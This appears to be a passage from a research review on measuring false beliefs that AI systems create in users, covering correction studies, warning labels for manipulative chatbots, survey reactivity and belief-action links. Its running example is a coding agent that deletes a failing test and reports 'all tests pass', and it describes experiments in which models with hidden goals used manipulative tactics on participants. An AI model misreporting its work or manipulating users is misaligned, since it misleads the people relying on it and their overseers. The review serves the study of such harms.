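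Some of this fall may reflect what people were willing to report, since few would want to defend a belief after learning that an AI had misled them. But the fourth experiment also gave the corrective conversation to people who had heard the case against a theory, and their belief in it remained lower. This suggests that people were responding to the content of the correction and not just rejecting what the first AI had said. The third rating came immediately after the correction, so it doesn't measure whether the old belief returned a week later. The average can also fall even if the correction fails to convince some people.

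A correction aimed at false claims is less suited to a conversation that misled someone with true ones. When GPT-4o had to be truthful, few of the claims it made in support of the conspiracy were false, so a second model told to rebut falsehoods would have had little to rebut and would have needed to supply the missing context instead. Similarly, if an agent deletes a test and then accurately reports that "all tests pass", the programmer needs to be told about the deletion.

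Researchers can avoid most of the ethical difficulty by using claims that matter little outside the study. If participants read a misleading report about a bug in a sample program, researchers can correct it in one sentence at the end, and a participant who forgets the correction loses little. False beliefs about medicine or elections need a more careful correction, a later check that the correction lasted, and a way to reach people who leave early.

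### Marking manipulative messages

Another option is to warn people while the AI is still trying to influence them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface for this in a study of 488 people who asked an AI for everyday advice. They adapted the AI from Shen and colleagues' study of hidden incentives and gave it a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each manipulative message as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a message highlighted the manipulative words and showed the hidden incentive they might serve.

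People rated a belief statement related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a difference of about 12 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 16). People who saw the labels also trusted the AI's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0). In both groups, people's confidence in their own ratings rose by about 11 points.

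The labels were unusually accurate because the AI had to choose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. Researchers studying someone else's deployed agent would not have this access. The experiment also had no group that saw warnings about an honest AI. A warning that a chatbot may be manipulative could make people resist good advice as well as bad, and could let them guess how the researchers expect them to answer. Researchers could test how much of the 12 points is general suspicion by attaching the same kind of warning to an honest adviser, or by asking about true and useful claims, as Russo and colleagues did with corrected advertisements.

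At the end, Smith and colleagues told all participants the AI's hidden aim and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who had seen the labels still rated the advice lower than people who had not. The researchers did not ask for the belief rating a third time, so it is unclear whether the revelation undid the 15-point shift in the group without labels.

### What inspecting the outputs would have missed

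Someone who inspected only the students' websites would have concluded that the coding agent was the better tool, because the websites made with it met more of the requirements. The inspector could not have learned from the files that the students who used the agent did not know what was in them.

Transcripts are more informative than finished work, but they are difficult to interpret. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the manipulative tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). Two ratings on a slider were enough to show that the conversations had influenced people, but not which message was responsible. The participants' own messages were not a reliable sign either.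 Even with the labels on screen, people challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and about 40% of the messages contained no resistance.

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about a theory before and after discussing it with an AI. After Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 23.2 points, but the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. Anyone monitoring what these people published would have missed much of the change in belief.

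Asking people about the AI itself would also have failed to reveal the false beliefs. In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the AI about equally unbiased whether it had argued for the theory or against it. Those who had heard it argue for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. Misled users may be quite satisfied with the AI, so an investigator has to ask whether they believe the claim as well as what they think of the AI.

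## How asking changes what people believe and do

Asking people what they believe can change their beliefs or behaviour, an effect called *reactivity*. An investigator might therefore learn exactly what 100 programmers think of an agent's work and still be wrong about the thousands of users who weren't asked.

### Attention, suggestion, commitment and payment

Suppose the programmer has read "all tests pass", and the investigator asks, "Did the agent delete the failing test?" The programmer opens the list of changed files, sees the deletion and stops believing that the bug is fixed. Asking the question has removed the false belief the investigator wanted to detect. If 62% of programmers would hold this belief without being asked, and half of them check the files and drop it when asked, the investigator records a rate of 31%. Among programmers who aren't asked, the rate is still 62%.

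The question worked by drawing the programmer's attention to a fact they could have found but hadn't thought about. Even a question that doesn't mention deletion, such as "How likely is it that the bug is gone?", may remind someone that passing tests don't prove the bug is gone.

A question can also work by *suggestion*, because people assume that an investigator has a reason for asking. Say a programmer thinks that agents delete the failing test in 5% of sessions, and that investigators ask about deletion in 80% of those sessions and 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a deletion, given the question, is

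$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30.$$

The question alone has raised the programmer's suspicion from 5% to 30%. If the agent had in fact corrected the code, the investigator would have made the programmer doubt honest work. A leading question such as "How did the agent fix the bug?" can cause the opposite error, making the programmer believe the agent fixed a bug it didn't fix. A neutral question can do the same if people draw the misleading conclusion only when asked, as Johar found with advertisements.

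*Commitment* to an answer can make people slower to revise it later. A programmer who has told an investigator that a bug is almost certainly gone may be slower to change their mind when a customer reports the same crash. This matters most when the investigator questions the same people twice.

Finally, *payment* for accurate answers can change how people do the task itself. The programmer who gives a probability of 0.9 that the bug is fixed expects to earn 91 cents of a possible dollar under the quadratic rule. If they inspect the code first, they can answer with certainty and collect the whole dollar. In general, when the maximum payment is $M$ and the person's belief is $p$, finding out the truth before answering is worth

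$$M\,p(1-p).$$

This is only 9 cents for the programmer, but it would be $9 with a maximum payment of $100. Many programmers would then look at the code, and the investigator would be paying them to correct the belief under study.

### Games with and without questions

Economists have studied reactivity by asking some people to state their beliefs while they play a game and letting others play without being asked. Several of these experiments used a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among the members. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns most by contributing nothing.

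In an experiment that Rachel Croson published in 2000, groups of four played this game, and some players were also paid for predicting the others' contributions. Schotter and Trevino report that the players who made predictions contributed significantly less, although the two groups contributed almost the same amount by the end. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, ran a similar experiment and found no such difference. Gaechter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found instead that players paid for accurate predictions tended to contribute more than those who made unpaid predictions or none.

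Schotter and Trevino suggest that questions make people concentrate, much as higher stakes would, so they learn to play well sooner. This fits Croson's result, because the players who weren't asked questions eventually caught up, but not Gaechter and Renner's, because their paid players moved away from the most profitable choice, increasingly so over the ten rounds. The experiments also differed in group size, in the return on contributions and in how they asked about beliefs. Wilcox and Feltovich considered several explanations based on differences between their experiment and Croson's, but found none completely satisfying.

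Thinking about other people's contributions may remind one player that contributing doesn't pay, and another that the rest of the group is being generous. Gaechter and Renner did find that contributions followed beliefs slightly more closely when they paid players for accurate predictions. None of these experiments separates the effect of attention from that of commitment, since a player who has just predicted high contributions may also feel bound to act accordingly.

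Leaving out the payment reduces the risk but does not remove it. According to *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010), the unpaid questions in Gaechter and Renner's study had no significant effect on contributions. But in another of Croson's experiments, unpaid questions made players less likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

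*Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) compared paid and unpaid questions about a partner's next move in a game with very uneven rewards. One player chose up or down and the other chose left or right. The first player earned $3.80 for up and left, and 20 cents for down and right. Any other combination earned the second player 20 cents. Each pair played 36 rounds. In 40 pairs, the players answered no questions. In 46 pairs, they guessed their partner's next move without payment. In another 46, they gave a probability for that move and could earn up to ten cents for accuracy.

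The paid questions changed how people played, but only among the players who could win $3.80. The unpaid questions had no significant effect. Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that the large prize attracted these players to "up" more or less automatically, and that having to think about their partner weakened the attraction. On this view, a question changes behaviour when someone's quick inclination conflicts with what they would decide on reflection. That might explain why some experiments find an effect and others don't. Small samples might explain it too, so Rutström and Wilcox ran simulations beforehand to choose a sample large enough to detect a substantial effect. They can't attribute the difference between the two kinds of question to payment alone, because the paid question asked for a probability and the unpaid one for a simple guess.

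If the conjecture is right, asking will most affect programmers who accept any change that comes with a passing test run. Programmers who already planned to read the code have less to gain from a reminder. Unfortunately for the investigator, those who rely on test results are also the most likely to be misled by a report like "all tests pass."

### Insuring one payment with another

People who earn money from both a task and a belief report can use one to insure the other, which economists call *hedging*. Suppose the programmer earns $10 if they accept a change that works, and another $10 for correctly saying whether the bug is fixed. They think the bug is probably fixed. If they accept the change but say the bug is not fixed, they will collect exactly $10 either way. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the agent's report had not convinced them.

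Blanco and colleagues tested whether people use their predictions to insure against earning nothing in a game. Two players each chose X or Y. If they chose the same letter, neither earned anything. If they chose differently, the one with X earned 16 points and the one with Y earned 14. Each player also predicted the other's choice and could earn up to 15 points for a confident, correct prediction. A player could therefore guarantee at least 15 points by choosing X and confidently predicting that the other would also choose X.

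Of the 40 players paid for both the choice and the prediction, 13 (32.5%) gave a combination of this kind. Other groups knew that the experimenters would pay for only one of the two, selected at random. Hedging is useless in that case, but 12 of these 74 players (16.2%) still gave such a combination, many because they were guessing. The difference between the groups is borderline significant (p = 0.058 or 0.048, depending on the test). The players' own explanations are stronger evidence. In a questionnaire afterwards, 15 of the 40 described the opportunity to hedge, compared with 2 of the 74. Some of the 15 had not hedged but had expected others to, and chose their moves accordingly.

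In a separate experiment, in which 60 people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, Blanco and colleagues found no sign of hedging. The opportunity to hedge was harder to notice there and less valuable. An investigator can avoid most of the problem by paying for only one task, chosen at random. A programmer who thinks there is a 90% chance that the bug is fixed, and accepts the change, then has a 90% chance of $10 if they report honestly and a 50% chance if they hedge. The investigator has to double the prizes to keep the average payment the same. A few players in the other experiment still hedged when paid this way, because they wanted to be right in at least one task.

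### Which questions leave the decision undistorted

Random payment removes the insurance, but people may still change a decision if the investigator then pays them for a belief about it. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) give the example of a student who answers a multiple-choice question, then reports the probability that the answer is correct and is paid for the accuracy of that report.

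To put numbers on it, suppose that there are four options and that the student gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 30% and 0%. A correct answer pays 50 cents, and the quadratic rule pays up to $1 for the report. If the student chooses the likeliest option and honestly reports 40%, they expect 20 cents from the answer and 76 cents from the report, 96 cents in all. If they choose the option that they know to be wrong and report 0%, they earn nothing from the answer but a full dollar from the report. The payment for honesty about the answer has given the student a reason to get it wrong. (Random payment doesn't help, since halving both amounts leaves the wrong answer ahead.)

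This happens because the quadratic rule rewards certainty, including certainty of being wrong. Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, by contrast, a person who honestly reports a probability $q$ that their answer is correct wins the prize with probability $(1+q^2)/2$, which rises with $q$. The student has a 58% chance of the prize if they choose the likeliest option and a 50% chance if they choose the option they are sure is wrong, so choosing the answer most likely to be correct also gives them the best chance of winning the prize for their probability report.

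For some questions, no payment rule works. Pęski and Stewart ask when a researcher can design a payment that meets two conditions: an honest report always earns strictly the most, and the best decisions are the same as they would be without the report. Let $a$ be the person's action, $\theta$ the unknown facts and $u(a;\theta)$ the payoff from the decision. The researcher asks for the person's expected value of some quantity $X(a;\theta)$. A suitable payment exists in every decision problem if

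$$X(a;\theta) = \gamma(a)\,[\,u(a;\theta) + d(\theta)\,] + \kappa(a),$$

where $d$ depends only on the facts, and the numbers $\gamma(a)$, which is not zero, and $\kappa(a)$ may differ between actions. In other words, the question must ask about the payoff itself, apart from rescaling and anything that the person's choice can't affect. A suitable payment also exists for any question that doesn't depend on the choice at all. For a single multiple-choice question, Pęski and Stewart prove that, under mild conditions, no others can meet both requirements.

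A researcher can pay students to report how likely their answer is to be correct without giving them a reason to change it, because the payoff for the answer is a fixed reward times 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Paying them to report how likely their test score is to be above a certain level can distort their answers when the test has several questions. In an extreme example, a test repeats one question four times, with the same four options, and the researcher asks how likely the student is to get at least one answer right. The student can make this certain by choosing a different option each time, but would maximise the expected score by giving the most likely answer four times. The researcher can safely pay for a report of the expected score instead.

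In the deleted-test example, the answer to "How likely is it that the bug is fixed?" doesn't depend on whether the programmer accepts the change, so the question is safe. "How likely is it that you made the right decision?" is riskier. Suppose a broken change would be harmful enough that the programmer should accept only if the probability that the bug is fixed is above 0.8, and they estimate it at 0.7. They should reject the change, but they think accepting has a 70% chance of turning out to be right and rejecting only 30%. A payment that rises with the chance of being right therefore gives them a reason to accept.

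When a question passes this test, the investigator can truthfully tell people that they will earn the most by making the best decision and then reporting honestly. But the theorem assumes that the person's action affects neither the facts nor their beliefs about them. A programmer who can still access the code can fix the bug or open the changed files, so paying for answers can lead them to check even when the question passes the test. To prevent this, the investigator has to hide the code before asking.

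### Stopping the task to ask

Researchers often measure the *situation awareness* of pilots, drivers and surgeons by hiding their screens in the middle of a task and asking them questions. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The researcher pauses a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays, asks about the current situation and compares the answers with the true state. Then the simulation resumes.

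Moens, Lydon and colleagues (*Measuring Situation Awareness*, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and concluded that SAGAT is the best method available. They recommend at least two or three stops per session, at random times 3 to 6 minutes apart, each with 10 to 15 questions and lasting no more than 2 minutes. People should first practise in three to five trial sessions. To test a programmer who is using a coding agent, a researcher could pause a simulated session, hide the log and the files, and ask which files the agent has changed, whether the code now works and what the agent will do next.

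An alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which asks one question at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), Endsley combined 243 studies of these methods and their variants. The main measure was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had expected. It was 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. SPAM also harmed performance or increased workload in 40% of the studies that examined this (6 of 15), while SAGAT did so in none of 11, according to counts reported by Moens and colleagues.

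The 94% figure comes from the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. Across all 152 studies of SAGAT's sensitivity, it was 85.5%. Moens and colleagues note that the evidence for the method's validity comes from its inventor's own reviews, though many independent researchers carried out the reviewed studies. A more serious limitation for detecting false beliefs is that the 11 studies looked for harm to performance and workload. A question can change people's minds without affecting their performance, by prompting them to recall something or treat it as important. Moens and colleagues consider it unresolved whether SAGAT alters awareness.

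De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, are more critical of pausing a task to ask people questions. They argue that people forget details while they answer and may resume the task differently, and that a few pauses miss most of what happens between them. They also cite a study in which the interruptions did make people perform worse. They also object, in a point that applies directly to programmers, that people leave information on their screens so that they don't have to remember it, so blanking the screen makes them seem ignorant of things they could have looked up in a second.

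De Winter and colleagues had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank, and they wrote down the state of the dials. These answers were only weakly related to how many crossings people detected. The share of crossings during which they had glanced at the right dial predicted detection much better (r = 0.78). This is to be expected, since people who look at a dial as it crosses the threshold are more likely to notice the crossing. The stops were more frequent than Moens and colleagues recommend, and came at regular intervals.

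Researchers can record eye movements without asking anything. The recordings could show that a programmer never looked at the list of changed files, but not whether the programmer believes the bug is fixed. To learn that, researchers still have to ask, and they have to decide whether to hide the code when they do. Hiding it measures what the programmer has already concluded, while leaving it visible measures what they can find out when the question prompts them to look, which may be quite different from what they would have found unprompted.

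### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to ask once, after the programmer has decided whether to accept the agent's work, so that the question can't affect the decision. However, the programmer may have forgotten what they believed an hour earlier, or may report a belief that justifies the decision. Late questions also detect less. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that SAGAT is more sensitive to differences between experimental conditions when the questions come at random times than when they come at the end. The questions are also a surprise only the first time, since people who have answered them about one session will expect them in the next.

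Investigators can instead let one group do the task undisturbed and question a second group that sees the same material, so that the questions can't affect the first group's behaviour. This requires more people, and investigators can no longer match a person's belief to that person's decision. The second group may also think differently because it has no work at stake. Blanco and colleagues offer some reassurance on this point by describing a study of asset trading in which observers who did not trade predicted values about as accurately as the traders did. The questions can still influence the second group's answers, because a question about deletion can alert an observer as easily as a user.

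Filler items reduce suggestion if the investigator uses them consistently. If everyone gets the same questions after every session, including sessions in which the agent did nothing wrong, being asked about deletion is no evidence about what happened in this session. The programmer who thought that agents delete the test 5% of the time has no reason to raise that estimate to 30% if the investigator explains this practice. But fillers make the questionnaire longer, and the programmer still has to think about deleted tests. A filler such as "Did the agent change the database settings?" may also create a new worry.

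The *Solomon four-group design*, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, measures the effect of an earlier question instead of preventing it. Two groups answer a question before the event under study and two do not. In each pair, one group experiences the event and the other does not, and all four groups answer questions afterwards. For the deleted test, the earlier question could be "How often do you think agents delete tests that fail?" The table shows invented results for the share of people in each group who then believe the bug is fixed.

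| | Agent's report | Accurate report | Net false-belief rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier question | 45% | 19% | 26 points |
| No earlier question | 62% | 22% | 40 points |

The earlier question has made people warier and reduced the net false-belief rate by 14 points. An investigator who had questioned everyone beforehand would have reported a net rate of 26 points and underestimated how much the report misleads people who were not questioned first.

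This design needs about four times as many people to measure the 14-point difference as precisely as the average net rate, because with groups of equal size the difference has twice the standard error. It also can't detect the effect of the final question, because all four groups answer it. To measure that effect, the investigator has to record something people do whether or not anyone questions them, such as accepting the agent's change. If 80% of programmers accept the change when asked nothing, and 60% accept it when first asked how likely it is that the bug is fixed, the question has lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points.

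## Whether stated beliefs guide action

If 62% of programmers say that the bug is fixed, an investigator doesn't know how many of them will put the broken code into use. Some may reject the change, and others may accept it despite their doubts. Economists study whether people act on their beliefs by asking what they believe, then checking whether their choices are the best ones given those beliefs.

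### The best-response test

Suppose again that accepting a working change gains 1 and accepting a broken one loses 4, so the threshold for accepting is 0.8. A programmer who reports a 0.9 probability that the change works and accepts it has made a *best response* to their stated belief. Someone who reports 0.9 and rejects has not, and neither has someone who reports 0.6 and accepts. The *best-response rate* is the share of a person's choices that are optimal given the beliefs they state. It does not depend on whether those beliefs are true, so the programmer who reports 0.9 and accepts has made a best response even if the bug is still there.

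Most of the evidence comes from games in which two players each pick a move and state how likely the other is to pick each available move. Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list how often players chose the best move given their stated beliefs in seven such experiments, and add an experiment of their own. One of the lowest rates comes from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, where people played 14 three-move games and, on average, failed to choose the best move given their stated beliefs in almost half of them. Rey-Biel (2009) found higher rates in games of the same size, both when one player's gain was the other's loss and when it was not. The rates were higher still in the two-move games that Nyarko and Schotter (2002) and Manski and Neri (2013) studied.

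These rates are not directly comparable, because a person who chooses at random makes a best response half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. Suppose that a share $s$ of choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random. If random choice succeeds with probability $g$, the best-response rate is $b = s + (1-s)g$, which gives

$$s = \frac{b-g}{1-g}.$$

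| Experiment | Options | Best-response rate ($b$) | Share of choices that follow the belief ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel, one player's gain is the other's loss | 3 | 69.4% | 54% |
| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 64.9% | 47% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68.4% | 58% |

After this correction, 68.4% with four options is better than 75% with two. A programmer who can only accept or reject has two options, so a best-response rate of 75% would suggest that half of such decisions are unrelated to the stated belief.

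Habit can also make choices match beliefs at a high rate. Suppose 80% of programmers report a probability above 0.8, and 80% accept the change, but the two are unrelated. Their choices will still match their beliefs 68% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). Investigators should therefore check whether programmers who report high probabilities accept more often than those who report low ones.

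In one experiment, people's stated beliefs predicted their choices better than beliefs inferred from what they had seen, the kind of inference an observer model makes. Nyarko and Schotter had pairs play the same game 60 times. They asked players for their beliefs and also calculated what each player might believe from the opponent's past moves. Schotter and Trevino report that players made best responses to their stated beliefs almost twice as often as to any of the calculated ones.

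### Why choices depart from stated beliefs

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker conclude that people see a game differently when choosing a move than when stating a belief. Their participants' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves did, even after the researchers allowed for random error in both. A programmer may likewise think harder when asked about the bug than when deciding whether to accept the change.

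Another explanation is that people make mistakes, especially when they have little to lose. A programmer who believes that a change works with probability $p$ expects to gain $5p - 4$ by accepting it. Rejecting it forgoes an expected gain of 0.5 when $p$ is 0.9, but only 0.1 when $p$ is 0.82. Wolff and Folli found that people were more likely to make a best response when, given their stated beliefs, they would expect to lose a lot by a mistake. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksman in which people who gave one move a probability above 85% made best responses 70% to 85% of the time, more often than those with less extreme beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found the opposite pattern, so extreme answers do not always predict actions best.

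Wolff and Folli propose that many people have no single probability in mind. In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs and draws one from it at random whenever they need it, once to act and again to answer a question. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a draw points to a different action from the person's average belief. With two options, the action matches the stated belief if both draws point the same way, so the best-response rate is

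$$\varepsilon^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

For example, a programmer's estimate might average 0.85 but fall below 0.8 a fifth of the time. Their decision will then conflict with their stated belief in 32% of cases, although they act against their average belief in only 20%.

Wolff and Folli developed this explanation after a surprising result. They asked 55 people to choose one of four labelled boxes in each of 24 rounds. People won €7 if their choice differed from that of a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment. Before choosing, they saw up to 360 of the earlier choices. Overall, seeing more of these choices did not make people act on their beliefs more often. They did so more often when the information agreed with the belief they went on to report, and less often when it didn't. The model can explain this, because evidence that contradicts an expectation can leave people less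 certain.

Since they had fitted the explanation to existing data, Wolff and Folli tested it on new participants. They asked 58 people for their beliefs twice, seven seconds apart, in each of six rounds. Only five people named the same box as least likely both times in every round, and 30 changed their answer in at least half of the rounds. The researchers had said they were interested in whether estimates change, which may have encouraged some of these changes. But people whose choice had matched their first answer were about 20 percentage points less likely to change that answer, as the model predicts.

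In a further experiment, people were more likely to act on their stated belief when they said they were more certain than usual, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of certainty. A rule set in advance excluded 30 of the 109 people who finished from this result because, at least half the time, they chose the box they had called most likely to match the other person's, which was the worst choice. Some of them may have misunderstood the task. The result is still another reason to ask programmers how certain they are, since someone who answers 0.7 once and 0.9 the next time may make different decisions if the threshold for acting is 0.8.

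People can also have good reasons to act against a belief. Schotter and Trevino describe a repeated game in which some players deliberately gave up earnings by choosing a move that was not their best response, to teach their opponent to expect that move. Similarly, a programmer who thinks a change probably works might reject it because the report on it was too short, hoping to get fuller reports in future.

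### Inflation, shares and party loyalty

Beliefs that people state in surveys can also guide their financial choices. In a study by Armantier and colleagues (2013) that Schotter and Trevino describe, people took an online survey about future inflation, did some unrelated tasks, then made ten choices between two investments. One investment's payout depended on inflation over the next year. The other paid a fixed amount, which rose from $100 to $550 over the ten choices. The point at which people switched to the fixed investment indicated how much inflation they expected, and it was highly correlated with their survey answers. People whose expectations changed between surveys tended to adjust their choices by about as much as theory predicts.

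Beliefs about the stock market have a weaker link to real portfolios. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) matched wealthy investors' survey answers with records of their holdings. Investors who expected higher returns held more shares, but the differences were small on average and larger among those who paid more attention and traded more often. Changes in belief did little to predict when investors would trade, but helped predict what they bought or sold when they did. A false belief about an agent's work may similarly have no visible effect until the programmer next has to make a decision.

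Some people state beliefs that they would not bet on. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans gave much more similar answers to factual questions when they could earn small payments for answering correctly or admitting that they didn't know. Many of the unpaid answers had apparently expressed party loyalty. Similarly, a programmer who resents coding agents might say that an agent hasn't fixed a bug but accept its change anyway.

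### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

An AI can change beliefs without changing behaviour by a similar amount. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both in nine experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic.

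About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the rest, they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

Everyone then had two chances to act. People in the policy experiments could sign a petition and give some of their bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a campaign group. People in the finance experiments could ask to see an adviser and invest a further bonus in the strategy they had chosen. People in the health experiments could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

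Each cell in the table gives the percentage of people with that outcome in three groups, in this order: those who read the cards, those who talked to the model when it had only a hidden goal, and those who talked to it when it had manipulative instructions. "View strengthened" covers people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the opposite side.

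| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Changed sides | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Gave up or invested bonus money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

The model changed beliefs most in the finance experiments, where it also made people more willing to invest their own bonus, but not significantly more likely to ask for an adviser. In the policy experiments, it changed views and increased signatures, but the rise in donations was not significant. In the health experiments, the model instructed to be manipulative made more people change sides, but neither it nor the model without those instructions changed what people did. The model without those instructions also strengthened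 fewer views than the cards did.

The model may have affected donations. The manipulative version multiplied the odds of signing a petition by 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.58) and the odds of donating by 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58). The effects could be equally large, but fewer people donated, so the second estimate is less precise. In the finance task, people could invest only in the strategy they had settled on, whichever fund it favoured. The extra investment therefore shows that they were more willing to back their own plan, but not necessarily that they followed the model's advice. The figures describe whole groups, so they do not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who acted.

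With manipulative instructions, 30.3% of the model's replies in the policy experiments contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three topics, the instructions made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, all three about beliefs.

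Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to side with the model after conversations in which it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Another language model identified the tactics, and its labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear cases, but those of human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Even so, counting manipulative tactics would have been a poor way to estimate how many people changed their views.

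The relationship between belief and action also varied by country. In the policy and health experiments, the model and the cards strengthened fewer people's views in India than in the UK or the US, but Indian participants were more likely to commit to action, including giving up money. An investigator who measured only beliefs would therefore have misjudged where people were most likely to act. These experiments did not measure false beliefs, though, because support for a policy or a preference for a supplement is neither true nor false.

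### Trust in the adviser

What people say about an AI adviser can be a poor guide to what they do with its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount: they were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

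This doesn't show that people ignored what they believed, because they could have found ChatGPT very convincing and still had no reason to change their minds. Unlike Gemini in the DeepMind experiments, ChatGPT wasn't instructed to push people in either direction, and it endorsed what the person already planned in 87% of conversations. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was about £36 for human advisers and £37 for ChatGPT.

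Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found another gap between description and action. They varied how humanlike a chatbot was for 2,400 people in six countries, then let people entrust points to it in a game with real rewards. Compared with people who talked to the least humanlike version, those who talked to the most humanlike one described it as more humanlike, but they entrusted no more points to it and rated its competence about the same. Competence matters more than a friendly manner when people decide what to entrust to a machine, so the belief most relevant to the decision had probably not changed.

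Stated trust predicts decisions better when the question about trust is closely related to the decision. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, people learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. People whose trust was high were more likely to switch answers when the AI disagreed with their initial answer on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

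The correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95. It was this high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions by trust rating before calculating it, which averages out most of the differences between people. The correlation for single decisions would be lower. They also tried to estimate trust from the record of each interaction, without asking people, but could not reliably identify when it was high or low.

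Even an accurate belief about an AI does not fully determine whether someone will rely on it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) asked 240 people how likely the AI was to get the next problem right and how confident they were of solving it themselves. They then chose whether to answer it or delegate it to the AI. The odds of delegating were about 1.21 times as high when belief in the AI was 10 points higher, and about 0.86 times as high when self-confidence was 10 points higher. Two programmers with the same opinion of an agent may therefore treat its work differently because one is more confident of doing the job well.

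People also carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one kind of task to another. When their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. A programmer who wrongly thinks that an agent fixed a bug may therefore rely too much on the documentation it writes.

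### Reading beliefs from choices

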